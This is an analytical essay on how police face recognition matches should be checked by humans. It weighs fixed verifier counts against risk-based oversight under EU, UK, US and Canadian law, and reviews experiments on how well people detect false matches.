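Critics object that the second check easily becomes a formality. The second reviewer trusts the first to have looked properly, and the first is less careful because someone else will look later. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, warns more broadly in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Police have seldom had reviewers' accuracy measured, and it cannot be inferred from their signatures. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, operational studies of live face recognition had not reported the accuracy of the human operators.

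This is a serious objection to requiring a number of reviewers and nothing more. A single reviewer can also approve a match without looking, but a second signature may make a poor check appear sound. Supporters can answer by adding conditions that an auditor can also verify: the second reviewer must not see the first answer, each must record reasons, and the log must include rejections. The police could also add known false matches to the queue and see who approves them. If the second reviewer never disagrees with the first in a thousand cases, either the first is unusually accurate or the second isn't checking the matches, and the police couldn't make this comparison with only one reviewer per case.

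Delay matters most in live recognition, where the person may be gone within a minute. Western Australia's trial already had an operator and an engagement officer on duty, so a second confirmation needed no extra person. A small team with one trained reviewer would have more trouble, though a colleague could check the images remotely. Retrospective searches usually leave more time, but New York permits them to counter an imminent threat such as a terrorist plot. Even a short wait could then do harm, but so could a false match that sent officers to the wrong address.

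One solution is a narrow emergency exception, with a second review as soon as possible afterwards. The US federal *Biometric Technology Report* (DHS, DOJ and OSTP, 2024) recommends a similar exception to a different safeguard, with police setting a minimum similarity threshold and overriding it only in urgent circumstances. An exception brings back some of the discretion that a fixed number was meant to remove. Officers would have to record each use and justify it to someone else, or busy departments might start to treat every case as urgent.

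The third objection is that experts are scarce and a fixed number wastes their time on easy cases. Dutch figures give an idea of the extra work involved. According to Security Management's *Meer gezichten herkend van onbekende verdachten*, police submitted 2,022 images for comparison in 2024. Of these, 884 were good enough to search, and experts established 499 matches. If staff followed the written procedure, each match needed two further comparisons and each of the other 385 searches needed at least one more examination. That is at least 1,383 extra examinations a year, or between five and six per working day nationwide. The force saves far more expert time by rejecting unusable images at the start than it would by dropping these examinations.

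A second review would also add little work at the FBI if it covered only the matches that staff propose to send out. FBI slides record 3,110 search requests and 632 investigative leads in the 2022 financial year, so checking every lead a second time would add two or three reviews per working day. Reviewing whole candidate lists twice would take much more work. Police forces and other agencies ran 152,565 searches of the FBI's photo database between the 2017 financial year and April 2019, according to Del Greco, and each search returned 20 candidates by default. The work added by requiring a fixed number of verifiers thus depends on whether the rule covers every search or only the matches that police want to act on.

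Better software can give reviewers more work. The share of Dutch police searches that found a match rose from 20% in 2022 to 56% in 2024, after the police introduced a new algorithm. Their procedure requires two expert comparisons for each additional match, even when the match is so clear that a second look seems pointless. Supporters of a fixed number reply that someone has to decide which matches are clear, and that a reviewer who has just made a mistake will often think the case was easy. This argument is much weaker if the police can identify the difficult cases in some other way.

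## The case for matching human review to risk and context

A fixed number of verifiers applies the same check to identifications with very different consequences, from a visitor being asked for a ticket to someone being put in a cell. Supporters of relevance-based oversight want checks to be stricter when a mistake could do more harm, so they consider two reviewers too many for some identifications and far too few for others. They would also rather specify what reviewers must know and be able to do than how many there must be.

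### An airport gate and an arrest

Suppose an airport gate with face recognition fails to recognise a traveller. An officer compares her face with her passport, asks a question or two and lets her board. This missed match delays her by a few minutes, and one officer can correct it because the traveller is present and carries a document. A second officer would lengthen the queue and add very little. If the gate fails more often for older travellers, the airport needs a better gate, because extra staff would not make it more accurate.

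Suppose detectives have a blurred still from a shop camera and search a national database of photographs. From the candidate list, a reviewer picks a man who looks like the thief. He isn't there to answer questions and doesn't know about the search. If he is the wrong man and police arrest him, he may lose his job before they discover the mistake. A false match linked Kimberlee Williams to a bank fraud in Maryland. Her lawyers say she spent six months in jail, Eurasia Review reports.

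Relevance-based oversight would let one officer check the traveller but could require more than just two signatures before the arrest: an examiner with tested skill, a colleague who does not know the examiner's conclusion, and evidence independent of the photographs. The check could also vary within a single case. One reviewer might be enough to record the man's name as a lead, because nothing happens to him as a result. The fuller check would follow when detectives want a warrant.

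Grading review by the consequences of each identification can overlook minor harms that add up. A man who resembles a wanted person may be stopped outside every station with a camera, and a rule that treats each stop as minor does not account for their combined effect on him.

### Skill, numbers and other evidence

A simple calculation can compare how the number of reviewers, their skill and other evidence affect accuracy. A novice with the d′ of 1.24 that Edakoth and colleagues found on their hardest pairs, and no bias towards either answer, accepts about 73% of true matches and 27% of false ones. If two such novices must both confirm a match, and their errors are unrelated, each of these rates is squared. Assuming unrelated errors is generous, since a lookalike who fools one person may well fool another.

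Ann, the reviewer in the earlier example, has a d′ of 2. Suppose detectives also obtain phone records, which place 95% of correctly identified suspects near the scene and, by coincidence, 10% of wrongly identified ones. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

| Check | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One novice | 73% | 27% |
| Two novices, both must confirm | 54% | 7% |
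| Ann alone | 84% | 16% |
| Ann and phone records | 80% | 2% |
| Two novices and phone records | 51% | 1% |

Working alone, Ann rejects far fewer true matches than the two novices but accepts twice as many false ones, so skill at her level does not make up for the missing second reviewer. Phone records change the result much more than a second reviewer does. Once detectives have them, the novices' advantage shrinks to about one false match in a hundred, and they get it by rejecting nearly half of the true matches. The case for one expert with other evidence therefore rests mainly on the other evidence. It also depends on the expert being better than a novice, and a job title is not proof of that.

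### When a human counts as having decided

Under many laws, the test is whether a person took the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, notes that the right covers only decisions that meet all of these criteria. Police work falls under a parallel law, Directive 2016/680. Its Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or a significant effect, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, at minimum the right to human intervention.

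Neither text states how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. On a literal reading, one click might be enough. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union made that reading harder to defend. The German agency SCHUFA calculated a score, and a lender then decided whether to grant a loan. According to a case note, *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, lenders usually refuse when the score is low. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even with a human at the end of the process.

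A defendant could argue by analogy that the officer who confirmed a face match was only passing on the software's decision. The defendant would need better evidence than a high approval rate, because even a careful reviewer in Perth would have approved nearly every alert.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force on this subject since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local government innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that a token check is not enough, and that reviewers should be competent and act in good time. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it names one factor to consider, the extent to which profiling produced the decision. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict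 their behaviour. A face match is only a proposed identification, so this factor may give little guidance on face recognition.

The Act relaxed the general British rules on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that people would lose the right to meaningful human involvement except in decisions using "special category" data. Biometric data used to identify someone belongs to that category, so the stricter rule still applies to face recognition.

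For the police, the stricter rule is in section 50B of the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*. A force may not take a significant adverse decision based on biometric identification without meaningful human involvement, unless the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises it. If the law authorises a solely automated decision, the person must normally be able to learn of it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. The force can withhold these safeguards where necessary to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but a human must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Because this review follows the decision, it comes too late to prevent the harm to someone already under arrest.

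The test for the intelligence services is much easier to pass. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A process in which an analyst has a reject button but never looks at the screen would presumably pass this test, but it should fail the one for the police.

### A trained person with power to refuse

Since July 2021, Chapter 43.386 of the Revised Code of Washington has required "meaningful human review" when a state or local agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including in criminal justice. The law defines this as review or oversight by "one or more individuals" who have completed the required training and have authority to alter the decision. The training must cover the system's capabilities and limitations and how to interpret and act on its output.

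Quartz's *Microsoft is shaping facial recognition bills across the US* criticised this definition for letting an agency use face recognition to deny someone housing or a job as long as a trained person has the power to overturn the result. The definition does not require the reviewer to examine the photographs closely, give reasons or pass a test of face comparison. In effect, Washington fixes the number of reviewers at one and requires that person to be trained.

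Other parts of the statute do more, requiring agencies to test a system under operational conditions before using it for such decisions and to explain publicly how they will address error rates above 1%. Agencies must also keep records good enough for an audit and disclose their use of face recognition to criminal defendants before trial. The chapter exempts agencies that work with a federal agency to check travellers' identities at airports, so it may not cover the officer at the departure gate at all.

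### Duties that rise with the stakes

Canada has gone furthest in writing rules that tie human review to risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version before a 2025 amendment, sorts systems into four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions have very high impacts that are often irreversible. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points for human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The directive governs federal administrative decisions, which departments typically make when they deliver services, so it is more useful here as a design than as a rule for arrests.

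The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the questionnaire that sets the level. Its 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points, and its 41 questions about mitigation are worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% for Level I, up to 50% for Level II, up to 75% for Level III, and above 75% for Level IV.

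Suppose a project scores 90 points for risk, or 53% of the maximum. This puts it in Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department also scores 62 points for mitigation, the project's risk score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the project falls to Level II. The effect on the person concerned may be no smaller, but the older directive would no longer require a human to decide.

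The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen testing and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the division between the lower and higher levels but described the human's work in more detail. At Levels III and IV, people would review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. Departments would record the overrides and use them to find faults.

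Even under this scheme, the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets a minimum number of outside experts: one for projects at Levels II and III, and two at the highest level. These experts review the system before it goes into service and do not see individual cases. The impact level also applies to the whole system, so clear and doubtful cases get the same treatment unless the department decides otherwise. Whether police can reliably pick out the doubtful cases is a separate question, which experiments can test.

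### Criteria for checking a hit

The EU's rules on air passengers come closest to specifying how a reviewer should think. Airlines send passenger name records (PNR), which contain booking details, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares them with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate involvement in terrorism or serious crime. The PNR Directive requires a person to review every positive match individually, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

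This reviewer has a much harder job than a reviewer in Perth. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the automated analysis wrongly identified five out of six people it flagged, so a reviewer who approved every hit would be wrong most of the time. EDRi takes the figure as proof that the analysis is unsuitable for its purpose, even with manual review.

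In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union let the system continue but made the review stricter. According to the commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, the court required objective criteria, set "in a clear and precise manner", that staff can use to verify a hit. Units must document their reviews, and the authorities that receive a result must, where relevant, prefer the human reviewer's conclusion to the software's. Once the procedure is over, people affected must be able to learn enough to decide whether to go to court.

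According to IEU Monitoring's summary, the ruling also bars self-learning systems that can change the assessment process without human intervention or review. One of the court's concerns was that nobody might be able to work out why such a program had flagged a passenger. Face recognition scores are also hard to explain, but this is less of a problem because a reviewer can compare the two faces without knowing how the software scored them.

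For face comparison, objective criteria could include a minimum image quality, a list of features to compare, an allowance for the years between the photographs, and rules for when the reviewer must answer "no conclusion". The Dutch police forms already contain some of these criteria. An auditor could then check the review against written instructions, whether one person or three people did it.

| Law | Who reviews | What the law requires of the check |
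|---|---|---|
| GDPR and police directive | a human, number not set | the decision must not be solely automated |
| UK rules for police | a human, number not set | meaningful involvement in the decision |
| UK rules for intelligence services | a human, number not set | an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision |
| Washington State | one or more trained people | authority to alter the decision |
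| Canada, Levels III and IV, before the 2025 amendment | a human who makes the final decision | specific points of intervention along the way |
| PNR Directive, as the court reads it | staff of the passenger information unit | verification of every hit against objective criteria |

### What would remain without the match

A corroboration rule concerns the case file more than the reviewer. The Eurasia Review piece proposes removing the software's suggestion from the file and asking what reliable evidence still connects the person to the offence, a test that any police force could use.

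Suppose the file on the man from the shop contains five items: the match, a reviewer's opinion that the faces are alike, a witness's choice of him from a line-up, his address two miles from the shop, and a phone record that places him inside it at the right time. If the match is set aside, the reviewer's opinion must be too, because it concerns the same resemblance. The line-up identification must also be set aside, since the match is what put him in the line-up. Of the other two items, the address proves little, as thousands of people live within two miles of the shop, but the phone record is strong evidence.

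The test should be whether the evidence would probably have looked different if the man were innocent. If it excluded everything police found by following the lead, a retrospective search could never contribute to an arrest. Detectives requested that phone record because of the match, but it still counts as support because an innocent man's phone would probably have been somewhere else. A witness's identification is weaker support, since a witness shown an innocent lookalike might well have picked him anyway.

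Washington's statute contains a weaker version of the rule. Police may not use a face recognition result as the "sole basis" for probable cause, the level of suspicion that American law requires for an arrest, but they may combine it with other lawfully obtained information. That information need not be independent of the match, so a detective could cite the line-up as the additional information.

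Detroit agreed to limit its police's use of face recognition in a 2024 court settlement with Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested four years earlier. As Eurasia Review describes the terms, police may not hold a line-up based on a face recognition lead alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a lead and the resulting line-up choice. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence and obtain a supervisor's review. Having a second person examine the photographs, even a skilled examiner, would not satisfy these terms.

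When a live camera picks out someone with an outstanding warrant, police need independent evidence only of who the person is, and an identity document may be enough.

Requiring corroboration means that some thieves whom the software identified correctly will stay free, because some crimes leave no evidence except a video. Police could keep the name as a lead and wait for more evidence, but they may never get it. Anyone who supports the rule has to accept some of these losses, just as the two novices in the table miss true matches to avoid false ones.

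### Vague standards and interested judges

Critics object that words such as "meaningful" and "commensurate" are hard to enforce because an auditor cannot check them by counting signatures in a log. In spring 2026 the rules already applied, but British guidance on the new test was still under consultation.

Supporters can answer that a standard can be made specific. The PNR judgment requires authorities to write their criteria before the review, which gives the auditor something to check. A headcount rule also uses open-ended words, since the AI Act's two verifiers must act "separately" and be competent. Both replies have merit, but a breach of a standard is still harder to prove than a breach of a two-person rule, because someone must show that a force's criteria are poor rather than just that it acted on a single confirmation.

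British ministers can settle some disputes in advance by making regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define when human involvement is or is not meaningful. They could declare that confirming a match in two seconds never counts, or require two reviewers before an arrest, which would set a fixed number of reviewers for the cases that most need one. They could also declare a cursory check meaningful.

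A more serious worry is that the organisation that wants to act also decides how much review it needs. Canadian departments answer the impact questionnaire themselves, and the instructions tell them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that has not looked into a risk therefore gets a lower score than one that has looked and found it. Publication, outside experts and, for the riskiest systems, high-level approval limit the harm this can do. But at Level II, where a wrongly low score is most likely to matter, the older directive required only publication and outside experts.

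An organisation may also claim that its software decides nothing. *When is a decision automated?* reports that when campaigners challenged a British tool that sorted visa applications, the government replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office agreed to stop using the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule on the claim. Canada's directive rules out this defence because it also covers systems that only assist an officer, as the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms.

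The AI Act also gives deployers some discretion. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's analysis from In Principle, notes that Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight and that no provision expressly orders them to oversee a system in use. Read literally, the Act might let them choose whether to have any oversight where the two-person rule does not apply. The analysis rejects this reading as contrary to the Act's purpose, but a police force that wanted to avoid oversight could still argue for it.

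The best reply is to take the most important choices away from the people who want to act. A legislature can require independent evidence and a tested examiner for every arrest, and leave officers to decide only whether a case needs more. Officers would still have an incentive to call an arrest something less, such as a voluntary interview. The law can make that harder by basing the requirements on what happens to the person, for instance whether he is free to leave.

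## How often a single reviewer catches a false match

Supporters of both approaches assume that a person who looks at a false match has a good chance of noticing the error. Experiments can test that assumption only if they use pairs of strangers who look so alike that good software has matched them, rather than strangers picked at random, because those are the false matches that reviewers see in police work.

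Edakoth and colleagues used pairs of this kind in a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. Untrained people caught about nine in ten false matches from the most lenient setting in the experiment and about eight in ten from the strictest. They also failed to recognise a third of the true matches.

### Twelve pairs of faces

The researchers ran passport-style photographs of 2,087 people through four commercial algorithms. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million. The false matches between these thresholds fall into three bands, for lower, medium and higher security. A pair in the higher-security band passes the one-in-100,000 threshold but not the one-in-a-million threshold.

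The researchers took three of the highest-scoring pairs of different people from each band, excluding twins, so that volunteers would face the hardest cases at each level. They also added three true matches per algorithm and made these hard too by choosing the lowest-scoring pairs that still passed the strictest threshold.

The 801 volunteers had no training in comparing faces. Each used a tablet to judge the 12 pairs from one algorithm, on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. The volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. None of them saw the algorithm's decision, which can sway a reviewer.

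The table shows the share of false matches that volunteers wrongly accepted. The paper gives the 8.5% and 21% figures, and the other percentages follow from its d′ and *c* values.

| Algorithm | Lower security | Medium security | Higher security | d′ at higher security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 8.5% | 10% | 21% | 1.24 |
| A | 6% | 10% | 16% | 1.31 |
| B | 7% | 11% | 24% | 1.19 |
| C | 11% | 11% | 29% | 1.06 |
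| D | 10% | 10% | 17% | 1.44 |

Across all four algorithms, d′ was 1.81 in the lower band and 1.70 in the medium band, a difference small enough to be chance. It dropped clearly only in the higher band. The researchers write in their discussion that detection rates there "dropped by more than half", but by their figures the rate fell from about 91% to 79%. The share of false matches that people accepted more than doubled.

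Volunteers called only 67% of the true matches "same". The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different", so the false matches counted as caught include some pairs that volunteers were unsure about. This is fair if an undecided reviewer stops the match, as the Dutch police rules largely ensure. If a force lets officers act on a doubtful match, reviewers would catch fewer errors than these figures suggest.

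### Why stricter settings leave harder errors

A stricter threshold removes the easy errors first. In a million comparisons between different people, software with a false match rate of one in 1,000 reports 1,000 false matches, and an attentive person can tell most of these pairs apart. At a rate of one in 100,000, it reports only ten. These are the pairs that the algorithm scored as most alike, and people tend to find them alike too.

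If reviewers perform as they did in the experiment, about 90 of the 1,000 false matches at the lenient setting would get past them, compared with two or three of the ten at the strict setting. The strict setting still protects far more people, so making review easier is not a reason for police to lower their thresholds. But the few people wrongly identified at the strict setting have a weaker safeguard, because the reviewer is less likely to notice the error. A force that uses a strict setting therefore cannot rely on a detection rate measured at a lenient one.

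Perth's live system appears to have run at roughly one false match in 600 million comparisons, far stricter than any setting in this experiment. Edakoth and colleagues could not test such strict settings because their set of photographs was too small to contain enough sufficiently close lookalikes. They expect reviewers to do worse at those settings.

Their hardest pairs were already more difficult than those in a standard laboratory test. On the updated Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose pairs researchers chose using an older algorithm, expert review and novices' ratings, people score a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75. A police force that certified its reviewers with such a test would probably overestimate how well they handle a modern system's errors.

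The differences between algorithms could matter to buyers, because volunteers accepted 29% of the hardest false matches from algorithm C but 16% of those from algorithm A. A buyer who compared the algorithms' accuracy would have seen little difference, since all four missed no more than about 1% of true matches at every setting. The researchers suggest that some algorithms may rely on much the same features as people do, in which case the same faces would fool both.

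This result is less secure than it looks because, although about 200 people judged each algorithm's pairs, there were only three false matches per algorithm in each band. Three of the pairs in the higher band appeared in two surveys, which leaves nine different pairs in that band across all four algorithms. One unusually confusing pair could account for much of algorithm C's bad result. Based on the statistical tests, another 200 people would probably struggle with the same three pairs, but the tests can't establish that people would struggle with other pairs from the same algorithm.

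Three further limits affect how far the results apply to police work. Every photograph was a well-lit frontal portrait with a neutral expression and a plain background, whereas a still from a shop camera may show half a face from above. Volunteers compared one pair at a time and never searched a candidate list. They also saw three false matches for every true one, which may have encouraged them to answer "different". Reviewers of live alerts in Perth, by contrast, saw about 31 true matches for every false one.

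### Choosing from a candidate list

Candidate lists are harder to check. The clearest evidence comes from the Australian passport office, which searches its database for people who apply for a second passport under another name. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) searched a database of more than a million passport holders with real application photographs, using the kind of commercial software the office used. They kept the eight most similar faces for each photograph. In half of the lists, they replaced the weakest candidate with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

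The first experiment tested 36 students, who had unlimited time for each list. They gave the right answer for 45% of the lists with adult applicants, 41% of those with adolescents and young adults, and 39% of those with children. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50%, but would have found none of the applicants. The students found some of them, but also picked many wrong faces.

In an earlier experiment by another team, people searched ten-photograph line-ups and made errors in only 30% of cases. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, while the adults' passport photographs were taken almost ten years apart on average. But ageing can't explain why people also did badly on lists that did not contain the applicant. White and colleagues think the size of the database was responsible, because software that searches more than a million people will find better lookalikes than a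 researcher who picks from a small collection.

A result from their second experiment fits this explanation. Participants did slightly better when the applicant was not white (52% correct, against 48%), although people usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, so the software had many more faces to pick from when looking for a close double of a white applicant. The researchers had not planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

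This software is now more than a decade old, so the results don't show how well current algorithms perform. In tests at the time, it placed the right person among the top eight for about 90% of searches of a police photograph database. Current algorithms do better, but Edakoth and colleagues cite 2024 work by Clothier and colleagues that found newer algorithms can make human comparison harder, because the wrong faces they return are more convincing.

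The errors in this experiment have different consequences in a police search. Detectives lose a lead if the reviewer overlooks the right person, but an innocent person becomes a suspect if the reviewer picks someone else, which can happen whether or not the offender is in the database.

### Practice, training and talent

People tend to overestimate how well they can match strangers' faces because they recognise their friends so easily. In Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*, the psychologist Megan Papesh describes an experiment in which researchers gave people 40 photographs and asked them to make one pile for each person shown. The photographs showed only two people, both Dutch celebrities. Nearly all the Dutch participants made two piles, while British participants, who didn't know the faces, made 7.5 on average.

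Papesh also describes a test in which shoppers paid with credit cards that carried a photograph. The cashiers knew about the study and had been told to watch out, but they accepted nearly half of the cards that showed someone else. An officer in the street who sees the person face to face may still judge a match wrongly.

Years of practice seem to make little difference. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that Australian passport officers wrongly accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when comparing a photograph with a live person. In a separate comparison, the officers were no more accurate than students. Papesh (2018), in *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice*, gave 30 pairs of photographs to 848 American notaries, who check identities before they witness signatures, along with 67 bank employees and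 35 students. Average sensitivity (d′) was 1.70 for the notaries, 1.77 for the bank employees and 1.87 for the students. Neither years in the job nor the number of identity checks per week made any difference, though older people did somewhat worse.

One likely reason is that people in these jobs seldom find out about their mistakes. A bank clerk who accepts an impostor's licence has no reason to think about that customer again. The notaries had also learned on the job, without formal training in comparing faces, so the result does not rule out that such training would help.

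Specialists do better. In their second experiment with candidate lists, White and colleagues compared three groups and gave participants at most 18 seconds per list.

| Group | Number of people | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who review lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked about 60 candidate lists a day but did no better than people who had never seen one. The examiners, who spend much of their time on detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, picked fewer wrong faces, but were just as likely as everyone else to answer "not there" when the applicant was on the list. Their expertise seems to lie in seeing differences between faces, the skill that protects people from false matches.

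Even so, the examiners got about three lists in ten wrong. The time limit may have held them back, because other studies have found that examiners gain more than students do from a longer look. The size of their lead is also uncertain because only seven examiners took part. The experiment doesn't show whether training made them better. The passport office had no formal test for selecting examiners at the time, but people who were good at the work may have been more likely to stay.

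A 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues compared forensic examiners, algorithms and "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces. According to the summary by Edakoth and colleagues, examiners and super-recognisers outperformed ordinary reviewers, and algorithms had by then reached or passed human accuracy. Whether people or software are more accurate overall now matters much less in practice than whether people can catch the few errors that today's software still makes. A person can be less accurate than the software overall and still catch many of them. Edakoth and colleagues think trained examiners would probably beat the 79% that their volunteers achieved on the hardest pairs, but they didn't test any examiners.

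The value of training depends heavily on what it teaches. Edakoth and colleagues cite research by Towler and colleagues in which novices became more accurate after learning to focus on particular facial features. But White and colleagues warned in 2015 that nobody had tested the existing training guidelines by experiment, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy. A legal requirement that reviewers be "trained" may therefore improve accuracy a good deal or hardly at all.

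Choosing reviewers by testing them is safer than relying on certificates or length of service. Individual scores on the candidate lists ranged from 20% to 85% correct, and years of employment did not predict who did well. White and colleagues suggest that employers select staff with tests that resemble their daily work. Such tests should score true and false matches separately, because a single overall score could hide the fact that a reviewer approves almost everything. The review article *Understanding face matching* reports that people who are good at recognising that two photographs show the same person are not usually also good at noticing that two photographs show different people.

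A good test result may not carry over to bad conditions. White and colleagues note that examiners outperform students most clearly on high-quality images, so the gap may narrow in the cases where police most need an expert. According to *Understanding face matching*, people also get worse at spotting mismatches when they work for a long time, lack sleep or have to hurry. Their accuracy on true matches hardly changes over a long session. A reviewer at the end of a long shift may therefore continue to confirm true matches correctly but let more false ones through.

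### When false matches are rare

In most experiments, half of the pairs show different people, but in Perth only nine of 292 alerts did. People tend to miss what they are searching for, such as a weapon in a suitcase or a tumour on a scan, more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If it applies to faces, reviewers of an accurate system will miss a larger share of its errors because those errors are rare.

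*Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) tested whether people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare, using photographs taken about a year and a half apart. One group saw mismatches in half of the pairs and another in only 10%. According to a later study, *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, the first group missed 25% of the mismatches and the second nearly half. In three further experiments, the researchers let people correct their answers, asked how certain they were, and gave them a second look at some of the pairs. The effect persisted in all three.

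Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell (2010), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, did not find that people miss mismatches more often when mismatches are rare. Participants judged 50 pairs of faces, the last of which was always a mismatch. Some had already seen 24 mismatches and others none. Those who had seen none did not miss the last one more often and, if anything, did better.

Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, point out a flaw in that comparison. The two people in the final pair looked much more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, with an average similarity rating of 0.56 against 0.20. After seeing 24 obvious mismatches, people may have expected any mismatch to be obvious and so missed the final one. This criticism is reasonable, but it accounts for only one of the negative results. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face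 matching* lists another, by Stephens and colleagues (2017).

Weatherford and colleagues suspected that feedback mattered, because Papesh and Goldinger had told participants when they made a mistake, while participants in the two studies that found no effect had not received feedback after each pair. In the first of three experiments, with 91 students, Weatherford and colleagues gave feedback only after errors. In the other two, with 83 and 85 students, they gave some students feedback after every answer, some only after errors, and some none at all.

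In the most recent test, reported in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 78 participants judged three sets of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches. They saw an algorithm's answer alongside each pair and received no feedback.

| Experiment | Mismatches in the rare condition | Feedback | Effect of rarity |
|---|---|---|---|
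| Bindemann and colleagues | none before the last of 50 pairs | no | no increase in misses |
| Papesh and Goldinger | 10% | yes | misses rose from 25% to nearly 50% |
| Weatherford and colleagues, photographs from the same day | 20% | after errors | more leaning towards "same", d′ unchanged |
| Weatherford and colleagues, photographs at least six months apart | 10% | varied | lower d′ overall; more leaning towards "same" only with feedback |
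| Weatherford and colleagues, selfies at least a year older | 10% | varied | more leaning towards "same" with or without feedback; d′ affected only with feedback after every answer |
| Kokje and colleagues | 10% and 5% | no | more leaning towards "same", no significant change in accuracy |

The null result for accuracy in the last row is weak evidence. Each set had 40 pairs, so participants saw only four mismatches in the 10% condition and two in the 5% condition. The researchers acknowledge that a couple of easy or difficult faces could have decided the outcome. In the 10% condition, the drop in performance on mismatches narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

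Taken together, the experiments suggest that rarity makes reviewers readier to answer "same", like Cara in the earlier example, but it is doubtful whether it makes them worse at telling faces apart. The shift toward "same" appeared even in some studies that found no loss of accuracy, and Kokje and colleagues cite two further studies with this result.

That change is enough to let false matches through. The table shows what would happen if a reviewer with a d′ of 1.24, the value Edakoth and colleagues measured on their hardest pairs, reviewed the 292 Perth alerts. The first row uses the response bias from the experiment, and the second uses an invented bias towards "same".

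| Reviewer's leaning | True matches rejected, of 283 | False matches accepted, of 9 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly towards "different" (*c* = 0.18) | about 93 | about 2 | 67% |
| Towards "same" (*c* = −0.5) | about 37 | about 4 | 86% |

The reviewer who leans towards "same" is right much more often but accepts twice as many false matches. Even a careful reviewer may do this, because leaning towards "same" is a sensible way to avoid mistakes when nearly every alert is correct. Almost all the harm falls on the few people whom the system has wrongly identified. The volunteers in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues saw mostly false matches, so the 21% it found is probably too low for a reviewer of live alerts.

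Feedback may make officers even less likely to catch false matches in live recognition. An officer who approves an alert and talks to the person usually learns within minutes whether the match was right, and in Perth it nearly always was. Each confirmation gives the officer more reason to trust the next alert. If the officer rejects a true match, the wanted person walks away and nobody learns of the mistake. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, also found that feedback changes how people respond to rare items, though their experiments did not involve faces. No experiment described here reproduced working conditions in a police van, so the effect on officers remains an inference.

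*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that researchers have found the low prevalence effect in professional groups as well as novices. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff and rare fake IDs, found the staff no better at the task than other people and attributed their errors partly to a poor awareness of how often they make them. Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison*, describe the same danger for fingerprint examiners, who may more often declare a match between prints from different people if they mostly see matching prints.

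Retrospective searches are different because most of the faces on a candidate list are wrong and the right one may be missing. Dutch experts found a match in 56% of their searches in 2024, so neither a match nor a non-match was rare. Where true matches are rare, as in passport fraud checks, reviewers are probably more prone to the opposite error, overlooking the person they are looking for.

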